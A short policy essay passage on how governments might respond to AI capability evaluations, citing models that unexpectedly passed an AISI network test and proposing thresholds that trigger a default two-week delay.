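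Evaluators can also choose the wrong test, so an elected government has good reason not to let a single score decide how it responds. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat Zero Energy, a test on an undefended network, but two did. If ministers had agreed to act only when a model passed that test, they would have had no reason to respond to earlier results that already justified better security. If they had promised to ban any model that passed, they would have had to impose the ban on evidence from an undefended network.

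A threshold could instead trigger a limited default measure, such as a two-week delay, unless a minister cancels it in writing. That would preserve the minister's discretion and give evaluators time for more tests. But somebody has to agree to the threshold first, and a minister who expects an unwelcome result may prefer to leave it undefined.
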